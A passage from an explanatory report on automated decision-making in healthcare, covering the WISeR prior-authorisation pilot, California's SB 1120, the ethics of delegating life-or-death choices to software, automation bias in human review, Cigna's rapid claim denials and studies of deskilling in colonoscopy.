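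Figures from Texas suggest that the first assessment there was often too strict or lacked information. The approval rate rose from about 62% initially to 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that did not pass at first.

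The best early evidence on how the pilot affected care comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the change in service use in the six states with the change elsewhere, using the two years before the launch and the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to the level before the launch. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need approval, which makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the fall.

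Neprash said the study could not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approvals that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Sen. Cantwell's office. Because the study ended in June, an injection delayed until July would have counted as missing.

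The study also measured the effect of requiring permission, which is distinct from the effect of AI. An engineer told Think Global Health, in *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, that CMS employees were making the final decisions and that the technology played little or no part. This is one person's claim, and it conflicts with CMS's description of the pilot. A trial could separate the two effects by randomly assigning requests to reviewers with and without the software.

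In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The pilot continues, and CMS plans to add more services.

### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 1, 2025, lets insurers use software to assess requests but bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make those decisions. Software can still approve a request without human review. This difference makes sense for patients, because a wrong denial can harm their health, while a wrong approval usually just costs money.

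The law also requires a tool to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about a group. An insurer that ended cover when a patient reached the average length of stay would struggle to meet this requirement. According to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, the law also includes rules on disclosure, discrimination and audits.

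The law would probably have done little for the patients in the UnitedHealth case, because federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage. WISeR is also a federal programme. Even where the law applies, its protection depends on the reviewer examining the case, and one who approves denials in seconds adds little.

### The case for scores

Ranking patients by a score can be more consistent than leaving the choice to doctors. Before 2018, most UK livers went first to the transplant centre for the donor's region, and the centre chose the patient. A patient's chances could therefore depend on where she lived and on how her surgeons weighed her case against others. A national formula gives two patients with the same details the same score, and a surgeon can't raise a patient's score as a favour.

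A formula is also easier to test than a surgeon's judgement. Attia, Webb and colleagues could enter different ages and see how the benefit score changed. The same test is unreliable with surgeons, who may remember the first case or answer differently on another day. Although the age problem is a reason to criticise this score, being able to detect such problems is an argument for using a score. Clinicians might have had a similar bias for years without anyone being able to measure it.

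A formula that is applied consistently also repeats its mistakes, as it did with liver cancer patients across the UK. Its design can also introduce favouritism. A committee that chooses a five-year horizon affects far more patients than a doctor who helps a friend, and it may not realise whom it has put at a disadvantage.

Outsiders also can't test a score unless they have access to it. The UK charities have asked NHS Blood and Transplant to have the calculation peer-reviewed and to explain how much weight each factor carries. Access is harder to get in the US cases, where it took a court order to obtain documents about nH Predict and a lawsuit to obtain the WISeR records. SB 1120 lets California's regulators inspect insurers' tools, but a patient who has lost cover still can't change one detail of her case and rerun the calculation.

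## Arguments for and against delegating life-or-death choices

Philosophers and doctors have argued for more than twenty years about whether a machine should make a choice that could kill someone. Consistency and testability are good reasons to use a score, but they don't settle that question. The main argument for delegating such choices is that machines may make fewer fatal mistakes. The arguments against concern responsibility, explanation, values and care. They apply most directly to autonomous systems, and to assistive systems whose users approve every recommendation.

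### The argument from fewer deaths

The case for delegation rests on three premises:

- The system causes fewer deaths than the professional it would replace.
- Patients will get either the system or the professional.
- A hospital that can treat the same patients in two ways should choose the one that kills fewer of them, unless something equally serious counts against it.

If all three are true, a hospital that refuses to use the system lets some patients die needlessly. In AMA Journal of Ethics' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2019), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson discuss a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue samples, who is considering a program that finds breast cancer cells in lymph nodes. The program reportedly detects 92.4% of cancers, while the human eye detects 73.2%. The Andersons can imagine someone suing a hospital that knew about such a program but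 didn't use it, if a patient died of a cancer the program would have found.

There is little evidence for the claim about deaths. The program in the example was a research project that Google had not released for use. Detecting more cancer also does not necessarily prevent deaths. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Utah's prescribing pilot has measured agreement with physicians, and the hospital alarms that reduced deaths in randomised trials worked by alerting people. Defibrillators remain the clearest case of a machine that saves lives by acting without a doctor.

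Some people would reject the moral premise because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. On that view, a hospital whose software kills a patient acts worse than a hospital that never installed it. But both hospitals are already treating these patients, and if a patient dies because a tired doctor missed her cancer, her death also results from how the hospital chose to diagnose her.

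### Errors that fall on different people

Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer in their lymph nodes, and the pathologist and the program make their mistakes independently. At the detection rates in the Andersons' example, the results would be:

| | Program finds the cancer | Program misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist finds the cancer | 676 | 56 |
| Pathologist misses it | 248 | 20 |

An automated system that replaced the pathologist would find 248 cancers that she misses but miss 56 that she finds. Those 56 patients could fairly complain that a human would have caught their cancer. The best reply is that nobody knows in advance who they will be. Every patient's risk of a missed cancer falls from 26.8% to 7.6%, so each has good reason to accept the change beforehand. Doctors accept a similar trade when they switch patients to a safer drug that has rare fatal side effects of its own.

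Using both the program and the pathologist would leave only 20 missed cancers, provided that doctors followed up everything either of them flagged, including the extra false alarms. There is therefore no need to choose between them in this example. Using both helps only if they make different mistakes, which Anderson and Anderson suggest is possible. If the pathologist missed every cancer that the program missed, adding her would find no more cancers.

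The reply to the 56 patients fails if people can tell in advance who will lose. Suppose doctors' errors kill 10 in every 1,000 patients, whatever their background, and software cuts this to 6 for most patients but raises it to 16 for a minority who make up a tenth of the total. Among 10,000 patients, deaths fall from 100 to 70, but deaths in the minority rise from 10 to 16. A patient in that minority would bear extra risk for other people's benefit. Such gaps are plausible because medical studies have mostly recruited white men, so their results are less likely to apply to women and people of colour, according to the Council of Europe's *Potential impact of ai on the doctor-patient relationship*.

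Using the software for everyone would be the wrong choice even if only the number of deaths matters, because keeping doctors for the minority would reduce the total to 64. But sorting patients by ethnicity would be hard to defend, and the software might do worst on a group that nobody had thought to measure. The hospital could instead wait for the developer to fix the problem, but 36 patients in the majority would die for every 10,000 patients treated in the meantime.

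### When the alternative is no care

Software that is worse than a doctor can still save lives where patients would otherwise see nobody. The Council of Europe accepts that remote care can fill gaps where health workers are scarce, though the care may not be of the same quality. A villager with chest pain and no doctor within a day's travel may have little to lose by consulting a program.

However, the lack of a doctor often results from a decision. A health service that installs a chatbot in a remote district may stop trying to recruit a doctor there. After a few years, the chatbot is still better than no care, but it is also part of the reason the district has no doctor. The Council of Europe warns that regions with a history of poor care could become test beds for AI while their access to human care stays limited. Being better than no care can justify starting such a service, but the decision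 to keep it should also compare it with the doctor the same money might have paid for.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the software works better than doctors on average but kills a patient in a way that nobody expected. There may be no one who can fairly be blamed, because no one controlled or could foresee what the software did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it to some degree. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning in use can't do that, and the machine itself can't be blamed. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

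Robert Sparrow used a similar argument against autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and rejected all three. His argument also depends on the moral premise that killing in war is acceptable only if someone can be held responsible for it. The medical equivalent would be that a machine should not make fatal decisions unless a person can be held responsible for them.

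Matthias's point about prediction is weaker for most hospital software than for a machine that keeps learning while in use. A hospital can insist on software that stays the same between tested updates. The hospital still won't know which patients the software will fail, but it can estimate how many. A surgeon who offers an operation with a 1% death rate doesn't know which patients will die either, but she is still responsible for offering it, explaining the risk and operating competently.

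People can also accept responsibility in advance. Before a prescription-renewal program starts, a medical director could agree to investigate every serious error, explain it to the family, and stop the program if errors exceed a set limit. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to hold an officer responsible for a weapon that truly made its own choices. It would be as unfair to blame a junior doctor for software that she did not choose and has no time to check. But a director who chose the software, set its confidence threshold, sees its error figures and can switch it off has enough control to be held responsible fairly.

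The director might still not deserve blame for an error that no reasonable test would have found, so part of the gap remains. Medicine already has deaths that are no one's fault, such as a fatal first reaction to a common drug. Many patients would probably prefer a lower risk of dying to a guarantee that someone will be to blame if they die. The gap is therefore a drawback to weigh against lives saved, and a weak reason for an outright ban.

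The gap in responsibility is more worrying when an institution creates it by agreement. Utah's promise not to discipline physicians merely because their names appear on Doctronic's renewals gives those physicians one less reason to look for the software's mistakes. By contrast, responsibility was easy to trace when England calculated exam grades in 2020, because Ofqual had chosen every term in the formula.

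### Whether accuracy can replace an explanation

Taking responsibility includes explaining what happened, which may be impossible with some software. Critics call a system a black box if even its developers can't work out how it gets from the data to its answer. They argue that patients and students are owed reasons for decisions that could change their lives, and that black boxes can't provide those reasons.

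The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine often does without this kind of understanding. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials show that it works, even though they don't fully know how. London concluded that careful tests of a system's accuracy usually matter more than an explanation of how it works. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses his argument to defend software that predicts patients' wishes.

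Anderson and Anderson reach a similar conclusion from the patient's point of view. They argue that if the cancer program became virtually 100% accurate, patients would not care how it worked, because the cancer is either there or it isn't. They make an exception for choices on which people disagree morally, such as which way a self-driving car should swerve when someone will be hurt either way.

Today's programs are well short of 100% accuracy, so an explanation also has a practical use. If the program marks the cells it classes as suspicious, the pathologist can look at them and may recognise a harmless artefact. She can't tell from an accuracy figure alone whether the program is wrong about this patient.

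Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, object to black-box programs even when they get the facts right. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. A program designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by their quality) recommends palliative care, which would keep her comfortable without trying to extend her life. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy. He can't say why the program recommends something different, but he follows it because studies show its recommendations lead to better results on average.

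The program might have predicted that chemotherapy would be very painful, or that it would not keep Alice alive until the birth. She might accept the pain, but chemotherapy would be pointless if she would still die before the birth. Unless she knows the reason, she can't tell whether the recommendation fits what she wants. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that she should be able to judge this for herself. They would object even if a family doctor who had known her for thirty years chose correctly but told her only to trust him.

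London's argument works well for a forecast, such as Alice's chance of living six months with and without chemotherapy. She can use a well-tested forecast without knowing how the program produced it, just as she can use a doctor's estimate. But a recommendation also involves a view about what is worth suffering for, and testing the program's accuracy can't show whether Alice shares that view. Her doctor therefore needs to understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs well enough to discuss them with her, as *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* also argues.

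A decision can be fully explained and still be unfair. Ofqual could have shown any student in 2020 exactly how its formula produced her grade, and she could still have objected that the grade depended on other people's results. A student who fails an essay is owed reasons based on her own essay. A marker can give those reasons by comparing the essay with the scoring guide, whether or not a machine gave the first mark.

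### Whose values a recommendation reflects

McDougall (2019) argues in *Computer knows best?* that a system can weaken patients' control over their treatment by ranking the options according to someone else's priorities. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a product of the 2010s that sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups. It ranked them by how long patients survived without the disease, regardless of whether the patient cared most about a longer life. Some people with a terminal illness would choose a shorter life with less suffering.

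Suppose palliative care would give Alice three months at 80% of full quality, or 2.4 quality-adjusted months, while chemotherapy would give her seven months at 30%, or 2.1. The program recommends palliative care because its total is higher, but only chemotherapy would let her meet her granddaughter. The arithmetic is correct, and more medical data would not change the result.

One reply is that the list is only advice, which Alice and her doctor can reject. But people tend to start from the top of a ranked list, and a treatment marked red may never come up. McDougall argues that a patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. Another reply is that doctors also push their own values. McDougall accepts that doctors often fail to share decisions with patients, but a popular program would repeat the same bias in every hospital that uses it.

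McDougall proposes "value-flexible" software that asks about the patient's goals first and ranks treatments to match. It could also prompt a busy doctor to ask about goals that would otherwise go unmentioned. Muralidharan and colleagues think this would help but doubt that a questionnaire could cover everything that matters, such as the date of a birth. Alice might also want chemotherapy only if the pain were bearable and her chance of reaching the birth were good. If a program showed her the likely results of each treatment without ranking them, nobody would need to put these concerns into numbers.

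Patients who compete for the same resource can't each set their own priorities for who gets it. The UK's liver transplant score, for example, has to apply one set of priorities to everyone on the waiting list, so the people affected need a say in choosing those priorities.

### Predicting what a silent patient would want

Some patients can't state their values. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman left with a severe brain injury after her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, with no sign of awareness, and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

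In many places, the family is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a question about what she would have chosen and a moral claim that her doctors should act on the answer. Relatives often get the patient's choice wrong. According to Earp and colleagues, they did only slightly better than chance in studies where it was unclear which treatment was medically best.

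Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a computerised predictor of patients' treatment preferences in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. It would use surveys of what people of similar age, sex, religion and so on would want. Critics objected that doctors might then let a young woman die because of what other young women prefer. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and other writing, with her permission or, failing that, her family's.

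As of April 2026 they had not finished a detailed prototype. The nearest thing to one is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its average accuracy was 70.6%, which its developers describe as similar to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. It would still be wrong about roughly three patients in ten. The figure doesn't distinguish between errors that would keep someone alive against their wishes and errors that would let someone die who wanted to live. Because the predictor was trained on a population survey, its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model trained on one person's writing would perform.

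Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people after interviewing them for two hours. They suggest that the study's 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If they repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched only about 68%. The survey asked about general social attitudes, which may be easier to predict than a decision about life support.

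Even predicting what S would have chosen involves a value judgement. She might have been so afraid of needles that she would have refused any drip. Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should look past such fears to her deeper values. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide which wishes count as deeper, and the program would then apply that decision to every patient.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) objects that a predictor of patients' treatment preferences either has relevant evidence or doesn't. If a patient once wrote to a friend about life support, her family should read the message, with its date and context, instead of a model's version of it. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a convincing answer, based on what people in general tend to say. Marchegiani proposes software that searches a patient's writing and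 shows relevant passages word for word.

This argument doesn't cover cases in between, where S left many faint hints that a model might combine better than her grieving parents could. But her family couldn't tell a prediction based on those hints from a guess. A search tool avoids this problem and lets her husband and parents argue about the same evidence. It could still mislead them if it missed an important message or found only things she wrote as a teenager.

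A more accurate predictor would create a different problem. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* suggests that families and doctors might feel morally or legally bound to follow it, even if they thought something else was better for the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that using it should be optional and that people should stay responsible for the decision. That may be hard to maintain in practice, because S's husband would struggle to argue against a prediction presented as her own wishes.

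### Decisions that may call for a person

Even if a predictor for S were accurate and everyone accepted its values as hers, many people would object to a program stopping her feeding without a human decision. They think some decisions should be made by someone who can be moved by the case, and software can't be. It can write sympathetic sentences, but there is no good evidence that it feels anything. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, say that philosophers should pay more attention to what care looks like when doctors deal with data as much as with people.

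The weaker part of the argument is the claim that being moved leads to better decisions. A doctor who is fond of a patient may put off telling her that treatment has failed. S's parents may be unable to let her go even if she would have wanted them to. The argument therefore needs to show what a person's feelings contribute in each case.

A program can identify incurable cancer on a scan, but telling the patient is a separate task. A good doctor notices when the patient has stopped listening, pauses, and finds out what she fears most. The Council of Europe warns that technology can block the emotional signals doctors rely on and make it harder for them to show compassion. This is a good reason to offer every patient a conversation with a person, but a weaker reason to forbid software from delivering the news, because some patients would rather read the result at home than wait a week for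 an appointment.

**Withdrawing treatment.** Most of the case for having a human decide about S comes from the other arguments: her death can't be undone, the choice depends on her values, and someone should answer for it. A person who cares about S would also be willing to reopen the question, for instance if her mother hesitates or a nurse thinks she saw S respond. Designers could program some of these triggers, but only the ones they anticipated. Her family may also need to know that someone understood what they were losing, even if the decision would have been the same.

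Many exam boards hide candidates' names so that markers can't favour students they like or pity, and marking by machine has the same advantage. But deciding what should follow from a failing mark takes judgement about the student's circumstances, which the mark doesn't record. If a nursing student fails a drug-calculation exam the week after her father dies, a person should hear her explanation before ending her training. That person also has to care about future patients, who could be harmed if a kind examiner let her pass. Offering her another exam would be fair to both her and the patients.

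Delegating other work could leave more time for these conversations, but the Council of Europe points out that a hospital may use the saved time to cut costs instead.

### Which choices are easier to delegate

How strongly these arguments apply depends on whether the choice is about facts or values, whether an error can be undone, how much time there is to decide, and whether the person affected has agreed to the delegation. The arguments neither justify delegation in every case nor rule it out entirely.

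| Choice | Fact or value | Can someone undo an error? | Time for a person to decide | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking a stopped heart | Mostly fact | Rarely | Seconds | Impossible at the time |
| Renewing lisinopril | Mostly fact | Often, if a blood test comes soon enough | Usually days | The patient chooses the service |
| Marking a state test | Judgement against a scoring guide | Yes, if rescoring comes in time | Weeks | The student has to take the test |
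| Stopping S's tube feeding | Mostly value | No | Months | Impossible now |

The answers can conflict. A defibrillator makes an irreversible choice about someone who can't consent, which would normally count heavily against delegation. But withholding the shock is just as irreversible, and there is no time to ask anyone. For S, feeding can continue while people deliberate, so lack of time doesn't justify leaving the choice to a machine. The delay is still bad for her if she would have hated to be kept alive this way.

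Consent means little without a real alternative. A patient who uses renewal software because her clinic has no appointments for three weeks agrees less freely than one who chooses it for convenience. Some hospitals don't ask for consent. The Council of Europe reports that many hospitals treat software that predicts patients' risks as an administrative tool, though some ask for explicit consent before using a program that identifies people likely to die within 48 hours.

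Patients can also consent before they lose the ability. Earp and colleagues discuss using their predictor to draft a person's instructions while she can still read and correct them. If S had done this at 25, she could easily have fixed the program's mistakes, and her family would now have a statement that she had approved.

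## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

Many objections to delegating a decision to a machine would be weaker if a person checked its output in each case and caught its mistakes. Hospitals already rely on this kind of review when a doctor signs an AI scribe's draft or approves a prescription renewal. The protection it gives depends on how many errors the reviewers catch.

### What a reviewer needs

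Suppose renewal software recommends more lisinopril for the woman whose potassium has been rising, and a physician has to approve the order. He needs enough time to open her record, and he needs information that doesn't come from the software, because he can't check the recommendation against a summary that leaves out her potassium result. He has to be competent enough to see why spironolactone makes the order risky. He also needs the authority to refuse. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a ten-minute form and annoys his manager, he will probably approve some renewals he doubts.

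Review can fail if any one of these four conditions is missing. A kidney specialist with two seconds per case will miss the potassium, and so will one who has enough time but sees only the software's summary. The teacher in Lowell who noticed the Massachusetts scoring fault had all four, and her district took her doubts to the state.

### How many errors get through

A machine that is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases makes 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of them miss 80, or 0.8% of cases. If seeing the machine's answer means they catch only 20%, they miss 160, or 1.6% of cases.

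Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians distrusted some correct outputs and trusted some incorrect ones. The last column below assumes that reviewers wrongly change 1% of the machine's 9,800 correct answers, which adds 98 errors.

| Review | Machine errors caught (of 200) | Cases still wrong | Cases still wrong if reviewers also spoil 1% of correct answers |
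|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 (2.0%) | 200 (2.0%) |
| 60% catch rate | 120 | 80 (0.8%) | 178 (1.8%) |
| 20% catch rate | 40 | 160 (1.6%) | 258 (2.6%) |

At a 20% catch rate, review adds more errors than it removes once reviewers spoil more than about 0.4% of the correct answers.

A more accurate machine doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors after human review. Suppose its error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but reviewers trust it more as a result and catch only 20% of its errors instead of 60%. Then 0.8% of cases are still wrong after review, the same as before.

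### Image readers who see the machine's answer

Experiments on automation bias test whether seeing the machine's answer makes reviewers less likely to catch errors. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

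Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, that no product in clinical use is wrong nearly that often, and that the radiologists' answers affected no patients. The radiologist study also compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done without any.

A newer study did include unaided readings. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, the readers' median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI switched on. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that people treat the absence of an AI mark as a sign that there is no cancer.

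Experience protected readers more against the AI's errors in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% clear without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% clear with or without it. Each group had only three readers, so one person who trusted the AI unusually little or unusually much could have changed these figures considerably.

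### Faulty advice from language models

A language model gives a conclusion in fluent prose, which is harder to check than a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether physicians would catch a model's errors. The randomised trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

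Physicians with the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the faulty advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That gap is an average over six cases, and the faulty advice contained errors in only three of them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

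The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so seeing more errors may not make them warier. This weakness is not specific to machines, because in an older experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

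### Citations and explanations

Developers often add sources or explanations so that users can check a model's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that cites medical literature. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

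The harm occurred mostly where the sources looked convincing. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. But a reviewer who checks only whether a source seems to fit can end up more confident in a mistake.

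Explaining the machine's recommendations may not help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Some reviewers resist bad advice much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, close to the 2% in the example above. Pathologists adopted the AI's error and did worse than without the AI in only 12 of those 120. They didn't necessarily catch the other 108, since they would have got some of those wrong anyway. Adoption of errors was probably low partly because they could check the AI's claims against the tissue image.

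These experiments tested health workers and medical readers, so they are only indirect evidence about teachers who mark with AI. A teacher who sees a chatbot's mark of 3 out of 6 before reading an essay might settle on 3 when she would otherwise have given a 4. Nobody would notice, because either mark is defensible. Texas avoids this problem in its checks by hiding the engine's mark from the human markers. A school could test its own staff by giving them all the same essays, with a sensible suggested mark on half of the essays and one that is two points too low on the other half.

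### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Unlike the reviewers in these experiments, reviewers in practice sometimes approve a machine's decision without looking at the case. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for the procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

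At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly 60 doctors full-time for two months. Even four minutes may be too short. According to an article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group, that was Cigna's target for prior authorisation requests in early 2022, and some of the company's doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

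One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have revealed. An outside reviewer then judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. In one company document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

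Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a later statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that PxDx is simple code-matching software without AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and pays most of the claims it checks automatically. The company said the denials made up less than 1% of all claims and came after treatment, so no one went without care. It added that doctors in its network should not have billed patients for the unpaid amount.

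These points limit the likely harm, but they don't show that a doctor reviewed the denials. The company's doctors may have been fully qualified, but they had no time and no independent information, so they could catch almost no errors. A patient who received a letter signed by a medical director would reasonably have assumed that a doctor had reviewed the denial.

A lawsuit over PxDx is still pending. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of it to proceed and dismissed the claims for denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Two named plaintiffs remained after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August.

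### The Polish colonoscopy study

Competence is harder to protect than time, because relying on a machine may weaken it. People have worried about this loss, known as deskilling, for years, but the first direct evidence of it in colonoscopy came from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

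In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

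Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) lists several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and it is unclear whether patients in the later period were randomly assigned to go without AI. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection rates were low throughout, compared with a US target of 35%. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant, and doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

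The patients also differed, but not every difference helps explain the result. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas.

A heavier workload is a more plausible explanation. The Hospitalist reports 2,177 colonoscopies, 734 of them with AI, which implies 795 in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three. If these counts reflect how busy the centres were, the doctors did about 74% more examinations after the centres introduced the software, and they may have hurried.

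Even a real loss of this size could be worth accepting. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose a clinic's detection rate rises by those eight percentage points when the software is on and falls by six when it is off. Its overall rate would still rise if the software were on in more than 43% of examinations. But patients examined without it would be worse off than before, and would have no way of knowing.

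### Later studies of deskilling

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

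| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so doctors could have become worse at finding small adenomas without affecting the figures.

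Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may be temporary. This is only partly reassuring, because a hospital that buys such software will usually keep using it. Its doctors will work unaided mainly when the system breaks down, which is closer to the Polish situation.

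Pedersen and colleagues report that a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. But doctors tend to improve over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Trainees who never learn to work unaided

Trainees have little skill to lose, but relying on AI may keep them from developing it. The inexperienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI, but most of that improvement disappeared when they stopped using it, so they seem to have learned little from it. They had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the results can't show what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the first day.

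Medical students may be less able to catch the machine's errors. In a randomised trial with 111 students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they would not have known when to ask for help.

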